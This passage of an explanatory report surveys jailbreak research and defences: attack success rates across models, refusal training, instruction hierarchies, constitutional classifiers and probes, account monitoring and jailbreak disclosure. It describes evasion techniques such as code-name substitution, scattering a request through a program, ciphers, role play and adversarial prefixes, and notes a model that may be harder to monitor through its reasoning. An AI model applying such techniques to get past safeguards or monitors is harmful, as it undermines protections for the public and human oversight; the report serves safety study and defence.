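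Timm and colleagues also left out dynamic attacks and present the test as a minimum standard. Failing it is strong evidence of weak safeguards, because the attacks require few resources and other companies have stopped them, but a model that passes has only been shown to resist common static attacks.

Results differed much more between companies than between successive models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which came before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also had no universal jailbreaks in these tests. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of safeguards with ChatGPT Agent that July.

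### Newer versions that are easier to jailbreak

A model update can fix one weakness but leave others unchanged or make them worse. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, but none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number was similar or higher for Grok 4.5, and the random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, had apparently improved only the safeguards against biological weapons.

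Franco's results for Anthropic's models are more surprising. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 against all of the study's attacks, but tested Fable 5.1 against only tree search and a single persuasive rewrite of each request. Franco therefore compared the three models on those two attacks, with 15,652 attempts per model. Except in the last two rows of the table, an attempt counts as a success if at least four of the five judges agreed that it was one.

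| ASR | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, excluding empty replies | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, excluding empty replies | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Both attacks, at least one judge | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Both attacks, all five judges | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

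Fable 5's attack success rate was about half that of Opus 4.8, but the rate for the next version, Fable 5.1, was three times that of Fable 5. Fable 5 had the lowest rate regardless of how many judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded. The order of the other two is less certain, because Opus 4.8 had a higher rate than Fable 5.1 when only one or two judges had to agree.

Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from empty replies. When it did answer, it did about as badly as Opus 4.8. Empty replies can't explain the results for persuasion, where Fable 5.1 still did almost 14 times as badly as Fable 5. Persuasion is also more convenient for an attacker, because it needs only one prompt and no feedback.

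One serious flaw in the comparison is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 months after the others and used a newer model to write the attacks. The newer model might write more persuasive prompts, which would raise the ASR even if the safeguards had not changed. Franco replies that a stronger attacker should have improved both attacks about equally and should not have made any requests less successful. Yet under tree search, the ASR for child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1.

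The second argument is better than the first. Writing skill may matter more for persuasion, which has only one attempt, than for tree search, which can recover from a bad start. The safer results on child safety show that Anthropic's safeguards changed, but they don't show how much the new attacker contributed elsewhere. Running the new attacker on Fable 5 would settle this, but Franco did not do so. Until someone does, it is reasonable to claim that Fable 5.1 is easier to persuade, but the exact size of the difference is not reliable.

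The models also failed on different subjects. Across the two attacks combined, Opus 4.8 had an ASR of 9.2% on cybersecurity requests, compared with 0.3% for Fable 5 and 1.2% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, where its ASR of 21.7% was the highest of the three. A company using a model for customer service and one using it for security work could reasonably disagree about which version is safest.

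### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute also measures how long its experts take to jailbreak a model. In his December 2025 talk, Davies reported that for some models the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. The institute's testers had still jailbroken every model they tried.

The time needed to jailbreak a model depended heavily on the subject and the type of model. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took about ten minutes. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The difference between subjects suggests that developers focused on the risks they considered most serious, as SpaceXAI seems to have done with Grok 4.5.

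Expert time reflects a person's ability to study each refusal and invent a new approach, which FAR.AI's costs leave out. The measure is also easy to understand. A safeguard that takes a specialist a day to break will stop many casual users but not a determined group with the right skills. But the result depends on who is attacking and what they already know. Testers who have broken one version may break the next more quickly because they have learned how the safeguards work, and a jailbreak that took seven hours to find may take minutes to copy. The times from 2025 are also weak evidence about the 2026 models in FAR.AI's tests, all of which came out after the talk.

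### Passing one test and failing another

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, but the model gave 620 harmful replies across all of Franco's attacks. Both results can be true because FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, while tree search and PAIR write new prompts for every request and can succeed hundreds of times without finding a reusable one. PAIR worked on 18.5% of the cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, another model for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks.

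The two studies also tested different kinds of requests. FAR.AI tested only weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have put the most work into safeguards. Franco's requests covered ten categories, including copyright, medical advice and hate speech, and many of the successes against Fable 5 were in areas where Anthropic has less reason to block every request. Fable 5's low ASR for cybersecurity in Franco's study is consistent with FAR.AI's result.

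Franco and FAR.AI got similar results where their attacks were similar. Franco's six fixed disguises almost never worked on the two Claude models they were tested on, and FAR.AI's static attacks were not much more useful against Claude. Franco's conclusion that disguising a request is no longer enough to attack frontier models is too broad to draw from two models by one company. FAR.AI found hundreds of static jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though many combined disguises with other techniques.

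In *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), 15 closed models from five companies also ranked differently when the attacker could adapt over a conversation than when the attacker sent a single message. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. According to Cisco's summary, the ASR ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. A company that chose a model by its single-message score could therefore have picked one that did badly in longer conversations.

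Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures prompt injection, among other risks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on that test, failing within 15 attacks 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Two open-weight models did far worse. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro failed 64.7% of the time, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* for the Kimi figure.

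These figures measure resistance to prompt injection, so they don't rank models by resistance to jailbreaks. A developer can train a model to ignore commands in a web page without making it any better at refusing harmful requests from its user. The tracker's jailbreak figures also use a different unit, the chance of success in one attempt. If attempts were independent, Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% on chemical-weapons requests would become about 59% over 15 attempts, so it can't be compared directly with the 2.3% for prompt injection. iAfrica reports that the tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

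The same test can give different scores for the same model name, because vendors change their safeguards without changing the name. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tests how models respond to dangerous biology questions. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores change from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that vendors keep adjusting the filters and other safeguards around their models. A published ASR therefore needs a date as well as a model name. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there is still no agreed way to compare safeguards between models. A buyer who wants to know which model is safer therefore has to check which questions and attacks each test used and who judged the answers.

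## How vendors train models to refuse and filter what gets through

Vendors defend a model both by training it to refuse and by placing classifiers around it.

### Training the model

Refusal training works on plain requests but is much less effective against people trying to get around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a random tenth of the prompts that testers had written to attack a protected Claude model. A version of the model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and the ordinary version to about 14%. This comparison understates the effect of refusal training a little, because the testers had developed their prompts against a model that already had it. They had also reworded many questions until little harm remained in them, which is probably why even the version without refusal training gave so few harmful answers.

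Refusals can also weaken from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. It also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Claude's website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Businesses that build on the model write their own system prompts, so their customers may not get the same protection.

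The simplest addition is to train on known attacks. The developer collects jailbreak prompts, pairs them with refusals and adds them to the training examples. This works against well-known personas and common encodings, but much less well against reworded or combined versions of them, or against many-shot prompts.

Developers can also train a model to rank its instructions by source. The developer's rules come first, then the system prompt, then the user's messages, and finally any text in documents and web pages. The training examples contain conflicts, such as a user message written to cancel the system prompt, and the model is rewarded for following the higher-ranked text. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers strengthen this "instruction hierarchy". It is the most direct defence against prompt injection and against jailbreaks that imitate the developer's rules.

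But a ranking helps only when two instructions conflict, and the reader who asked the publisher's chatbot for chapter summaries never told it to ignore anything. An attacker who uses an API can usually write the system prompt, which gives their instructions the higher rank. Timm and colleagues also note that models sometimes treat the results of software tools as more authoritative than the user's messages, so an attacker can gain rank by faking one.

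A reasoning model can compare a request with the developer's policy before it answers. In what OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, the developer gives a model the policy text and collects examples of reasoning that apply it correctly. The developer then trains the model on those examples with the policy text removed, so that the model learns to recall the rules. The method should help most against encodings and other disguises, and less against a false but plausible story. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

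Other methods change how the model represents harmful content internally. "Circuit breakers" train the model to shift its activations on harmful text away from their usual pattern while keeping those on harmless text the same. The model then produces nonsense or stops when it begins a harmful answer. A related method alters the activations during training to push the model towards harmful answers, and rewards it for refusing anyway. Neither method depends on the wording of the prompt, so both can help against calculated suffixes and unfamiliar disguises. Gradual escalation can still succeed, as Crescendo did against circuit breakers.

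A developer can also leave a skill out of a model's training. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic intentionally kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training. A jailbreak can't unlock an ability the model lacks, but a model that is good at programming will have some of the skills relevant to cybersecurity anyway.

### Reading the request, the answer or both

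Suppose a reader tells the publisher's chatbot to call the murderer "the heron", then asks where the heron was on the night of the crime. An output classifier checks only the answer, which is a sentence about a heron in a greenhouse. An input classifier checks only the request, so it may detect that the reader is setting up a code, but it has to classify the request before the chatbot has revealed anything. An exchange classifier checks the answer together with the request, so it can link the heron to the murderer.

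All of these are language models that read text. A probe is a much smaller detector that reads the protected model's activations. It needs very little extra computation, because the model produces the activations anyway.

Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it, so their classifiers have to check the unfinished text repeatedly. Checking only the finished answer would either delay every answer or come after the user had read it.

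### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, were based on a "constitution", a written list of rules about which kinds of content were forbidden and which were permitted. The version for chemical weapons forbade purifying restricted chemicals but allowed explaining high-school chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues used the rules to generate training data. A model without refusal training wrote requests covering every category, then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removed any refusals. The researchers then translated and paraphrased the examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. Contractors supplied ordinary harmless requests so that the classifiers would learn not to block them. If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples.

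The researchers used the data to train an input classifier and an output classifier. After each token of an answer, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. In simplified form, training minimises:

λ × error in predicting the text + sum over all tokens of the error in predicting harm

The first term preserves the classifier's ability to process text, and λ sets the weight of that term. During training, the researchers gradually replaced each token's score with the highest score so far. This matches real use, where the service stops an answer as soon as a score is too high, so a low score later in the answer can't change the outcome.

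People often confuse the results of three separate tests of these classifiers. In the first, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single jailbreak that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which was too much for a commercial product.

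Many of the best reports exploited the scoring instead of the classifiers. Some testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected details. The exercise also exposed an ordinary software bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype's partial failures matter less if a harmful project has many steps. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is:

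0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

Sharma and colleagues use a model of this kind as an illustration, not as an estimate of real risk. The attacker may need detailed help with only a few steps, and partial answers are useful too.

The second test used a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and required 23.7% more computation. It refused 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the model without classifiers, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When the researchers applied the same methods to the prototype's wider set of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. The second test's figures therefore come from a different system than the one that withstood 3,000 hours of human attack.

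Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a third test, a public demonstration in February 2025. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one. They used ciphers, role play and harmless substitutes for the names of chemicals. The test favoured the participants because they had an automatic grader to show when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would not have, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

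### The cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with two attacks that beat the first design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a request through something harmless, such as a long computer program, and have the model put them together. Or the attacker could have the model answer in code names, which the output classifier could not interpret without seeing the request. Both attacks worked because each classifier saw only half of the exchange.

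An exchange classifier closed much of this gap but needed about 50% more compute. The researchers then reduced the compute by having a smaller classifier read everything and pass about 10% of the traffic to a larger one. Many false alarms were acceptable from the smaller classifier because they led only to a second check, not directly to a refusal.

In the final version, a probe does the first check. It calculates:

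P(harmful) = σ(W · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations from every layer of the model, W gives each activation a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open model of 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

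Each example used to train the probe had one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with a harmless introduction, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that introduction as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm.

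If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the final decision gives the two scores almost equal weight. The next table compares this system with the earlier stages of the work. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight weapons questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

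| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Added computing (first row = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

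Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of the final system in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The paper confirms these figures and estimates the time at 1,736 hours, but there are three reasons to interpret the result cautiously.

Elsewhere, the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The single high-risk vulnerability might qualify by that definition, because it elicited answers to at least six of the eight questions.

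The results also depend on who did the testing. The two-stage system in the third row has a zero too, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty shows what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend, and better-equipped attackers may do more.

The numbers are also small. At the first system's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find about 3.7. If discoveries were random and independent, the chance of finding one or none at that rate would be about 12%. The final system is probably harder to break than the first, but these counts alone aren't enough to establish that.

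The saving in computing is much clearer than the drop in refusals. Anthropic estimates that the new system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0's traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The drop in refusals is smaller than the announcement implies. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older figure comes from the 2025 study. Compared with the researchers' own rebuilt version of the first design, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

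OpenAI has also described a two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues report that a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, examines only the conversations that do. Anthropic's first stage looks for harm instead of a topic. Checking the topic is easier, so OpenAI's first stage is perhaps harder to fool, but it sends harmless biology conversations, such as homework questions, to the second stage. Claude Opus 5 also uses a probe on every request, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so the design has moved from research into a flagship product.

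### Why most blocks can be mistakes

A classifier that seldom makes mistakes can still be wrong most of the times it blocks something, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones:

harmful requests blocked = 100 × 0.95 = 95

harmless requests blocked = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

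Only 95 of about 1,095 blocks are correct, or roughly 9%. The other users did nothing wrong, and five harmful requests still got through.

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. The next table shows three invented settings for the same million requests.

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
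| Lenient | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Middle | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Strict | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |

Going from the middle setting to the strict one catches four more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. A vendor might reasonably accept this if one of those four requests could lead to an attack on a power grid, though it would be absurd for a filter against rude jokes.

Checking in two stages works well because the second stage can clear harmless exchanges that the first flags. Of every million exchanges in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe sent about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second stage, and the combined system would have refused 500 (0.05%). Nearly all of the 55,000 must have been harmless, but most of those users would have noticed nothing. Some of the 500 may have been correct blocks, so the false-positive rate is at most 0.05%.

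### Fable 5 and its safety margin

Choosing a threshold is harder in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Anthropic sorts the cybersecurity uses of Claude Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing or debugging malware, ransomware, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can confirm who is asking |
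| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow in principle, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The categories are sensible, but a classifier often can't tell from the text which one a request belongs to. A defender studying a piece of malware and a criminal debugging it may paste in the same code. Penetration testers do the same work as attackers but with the owner's permission, which a classifier can't check. Some of today's high-risk work will also become low-risk as competing models improve, because finding a flaw counts as high-risk only if other widely available models can't find it.

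Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic blocks requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the safety margin. A request must look clearly safe to pass, much as under the strict setting in the example. The margin covers a large part of the low-risk category and some of the benign one, and Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

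The margin also gives some protection when a jailbreak works. An attacker who shifts the classifier's output only slightly gets an answer that Anthropic would have been willing to give if it had been sure of the purpose. It takes a more serious jailbreak to reach the content that Anthropic wants to block. When Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic argued that it had reached only routine defensive work. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that this would interrupt ordinary coding and debugging more often.

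To make mistaken blocks less disruptive, the service passes a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.8 as the substitute at launch and says that users saw a notice whenever it took over, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers detect the subject and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Professional defenders therefore have much less reason to pay for the stronger model.

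Biology had an even wider margin. When Fable 5 launched, almost all biology requests went to the weaker model, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Two months later, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had rewritten the constitution to set out more permitted harmless uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

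An update like this, with better rules and examples, can reduce both kinds of mistake at once, whereas moving the threshold reduces one kind but increases the other. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish how much the classifier misses. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85% came from more accurate classification and how much from simply letting more through.

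Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, combines both approaches. Its cybersecurity classifiers have a wide margin because the model is more capable, and they trigger more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic says they mistakenly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch. They also let anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code.

### What well-equipped attackers can do

One of Anthropic's outside partners tested Fable 5's safeguards by combining harmful cybersecurity requests with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. Participants in a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

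According to CNAS, Anthropic's model card reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said only that the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak, and at the end of June the company maintained that nobody had found one. The institute also found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026.

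The success of Boundary Point Jailbreaking is the strongest published evidence against relying on classifiers. When Zhu and colleagues tested it, it got nearly every harmful biology prompt past Anthropic's classifiers. A single run produced 135 different pieces of text that an attacker could place before a question. The researchers found that text that fooled the classifiers more thoroughly did not confuse the model or spoil its answers. A simpler attack on the classifiers got 84% of the prompts past them on two of the three protected models, but it reduced those models' accuracy by 10% to 14%. Most of the other jailbreaks in the study almost never got through.

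Classifiers therefore raise the cost of an attack a great deal without setting a limit on what a determined group can do. This is the argument for several layers. If three safeguards each miss 5% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, the share that gets past all three is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

If three safeguards each miss 5% of attacks, and their misses are independent, one attack in 8,000 gets past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, 5% get through, as they would with only one safeguard. Real safeguards miss some of the same attacks, so a vendor gains more from a different kind of safeguard than from another copy of one it already has.

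Two results from Anthropic's research support this. In the 2025 tests, about 14% of attacks succeeded against refusal training alone. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. In the 2026 tests, the mistakes of the probe and the external classifier were less alike than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

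But these layers are not fully independent. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the same kind of data as the external classifiers, so both would probably miss a danger that the constitution leaves out. Timm and colleagues recommend separate checks on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that the others can still protect against harm if one fails. The check on reasoning may become less dependable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

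An automated attack also has to fail many times before it succeeds. A classifier that evaluates each exchange separately may block a thousand attempts from one account without taking that history into consideration when it evaluates the next.

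## How vendors monitor accounts and handle reported jailbreaks

A vendor that stores conversations can review them for misuse afterwards. The review can take longer, involve a human reader, and compare everything an account has sent, whereas a classifier has to decide within moments, usually from one conversation. Anthropic lists "offline monitoring" among Claude Fable 5's safeguards, along with classifiers, safety training and controls on who gets access.

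A reader might ask the publisher's chatbot on Monday who had a key to the greenhouse, on Tuesday where the gardener was at midnight, and on Wednesday whether the inspector ever suspected him. The classifiers allow all three because each is a fair question about the plot and starts a new conversation. Anyone who saw the questions together would realise that the reader was working out the ending.

### Patterns across requests and accounts

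Automated attacks are easier to detect, because most of their attempts fail. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless exchange in a thousand, and an ordinary user has 200 exchanges a month. If these errors were random, only about one such user in 450,000 would get five or more flags in a month. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts and triggers the classifier on half of them would get 500 flags.

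A classifier's false flags aren't spread randomly across users. A toxicologist or a penetration tester may trigger the same classifier every working day, so five flags justify reviewing an account but not closing it automatically. An attacker can also spread the 1,000 attempts over 250 accounts, which leaves about two flags on each. The vendor then has to link the accounts, for example through a shared payment card or the same unusual text.

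Once a vendor suspects misuse, it can warn the user, restrict the account or close it, which can interrupt a project that needs many more answers. In September 2026, the Mint article *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reported that Anthropic had identified and disrupted attempts to use one of its models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Such announcements are evidence that vendors act against users as well as single messages, but they can't show how many attempts a vendor missed.

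Anthropic's public description of Fable 5's safeguards lists the kinds of request the classifiers should block, but doesn't explain what prompts a review of stored conversations or what happens to the account afterwards. A vendor has some reason to be vague, since attackers could stay just below a published threshold. But vagueness also leaves a user who loses an account by mistake with little basis for an appeal.

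### Access for known users

Closing an account achieves little if the same person can open another one. Checking users' identities makes a ban harder to evade and lets a vendor offer abilities that it would not give to unverified users. Anthropic, for example, is holding back penetration testing on Fable 5 until it can check identities.

Anthropic already restricts its Mythos cybersecurity model to selected organisations, including the partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Quartz (2026), it has also promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities.

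A vendor can learn who is asking from an identity check, but not from the text of a request. The vendor still has to monitor verified accounts, because the check doesn't show what users will do with the answers and because someone can steal or lend an account. These checks also favour people with an employer to vouch for them, and many people who look for jailbreaks work alone.

### Who may report a jailbreak

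Monitoring can catch those people too. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that testing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies and that legal safe harbours may not cover it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a nonprofit that does AI safety research. Both have reported jailbreaks to vendors, so they know the process well but have an interest in changing it.

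The researchers found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bug bounties that pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic also has a separate channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The table gives the terms as of summer 2026.

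| Programme | Who may submit | Payment | What participants may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Bounty | Nothing without consent; the NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Anthropic, weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Bounty on a sliding scale | Nothing without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic; they may also tell other affected vendors |

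Danger alone doesn't easily explain the difference between Anthropic's two programmes, since jailbreaks can be serious in either field. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute it to outside pressure, because the cybersecurity channel followed the US government's intervention over Fable 5. The timing fits, but a company could also reasonably be more secretive about biology, because software companies can often patch a flaw after an attacker learns of it, while protecting a population against a new pathogen takes longer.

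Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. These programmes cover more traditional security flaws, such as a way into another user's account. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 12 reporting systems and proposes a new one, describes Google's rules in more detail. Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends the fourth, content violations, to other channels.

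Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those channels. A user can mark a reply with a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form to report illegal content. The thumbs-down gets no acknowledgement and flags only one reply, though a universal jailbreak can produce thousands of bad ones. Google warns that the form may not lead to any action. Neither channel has a place to explain how the jailbreak works, which an engineer would need to know.

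SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

A company may have a legal reason not to answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a record of known risks could later help someone prove negligence. There is no evidence that this explains SpaceXAI's silence, which could also result from having too few staff to answer messages.

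Safety ratings do little to distinguish good reporting channels from bad ones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, gives a grade for risk assessment that covers much more than disclosure. In summer 2026, it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+, even though Google had no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks.

### From report to repair

The vendor first has to reproduce the jailbreak, so it needs to know the model and version, whether the reporter used the website, the API or another company's product, and sometimes the country. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. The forms range from seven fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

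Next, the vendor decides how serious the jailbreak is. In its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which accepts only jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic bases awards on how detailed and accurate the model's answers were. It uses an internal rubric and has sole discretion over the result, so participants can't check the grade against the rubric or appeal to anyone else.

Vendors also have a reason to grade strictly, because they like to announce that testers found no universal jailbreak. Whether testers found one can depend on how the vendor defines "universal", as may have happened in the tests of Anthropic's latest classifiers. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, finds that vendors dispute its severity ratings, set their own deadlines and don't promise to act.

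The repair can be quick. Suppose someone reports that the publisher's chatbot reveals the ending when a reader calls the murderer "the heron". The publisher can have a language model write several hundred variations of that message, using other animals, languages and ways of introducing the code name. It adds these to the classifier's training data, along with similar-looking harmless messages, such as a question about a real heron in chapter four. It then retrains the classifier and checks how many ordinary messages the new version blocks.

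Google has argued that bounties don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. These methods use a language model to generate variations of a known attack, and an attacker may think of one that the model did not generate. A vendor can repair a particular technique without waiting for a general solution, as Anthropic did in response to the Amazon report, but removing the underlying weakness takes the long-term work that Google describes.

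### The argument over secrecy

The case for keeping a jailbreak secret is strong while it still works. The vendor needs time to train and test a fix, and anyone who sees the prompt on social media in the meantime can copy it.

That argument supports a delay, but the bounties' terms have no end date. Security researchers traditionally keep a software flaw quiet for a few months while the company fixes it, and then publish. In the meantime they can privately tell other companies with the same flaw. Anthropic follows this tradition for flaws in its own software. On its page at HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find.

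Jailbreaks often work on more than one company's models. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (July 2026) reported that a prompt that had made ChatGPT produce graphic images also worked on Grok. Mindgard, an AI security testing company, showed that Grok would produce such images even though the prompt never explicitly asked for them. If a researcher finds a prompt like this under a bounty's NDA, it isn't clear whether they may warn the other company. The NDA's terms also make no exception for governments, which therefore depend on vendors to tell them how often safeguards fail.

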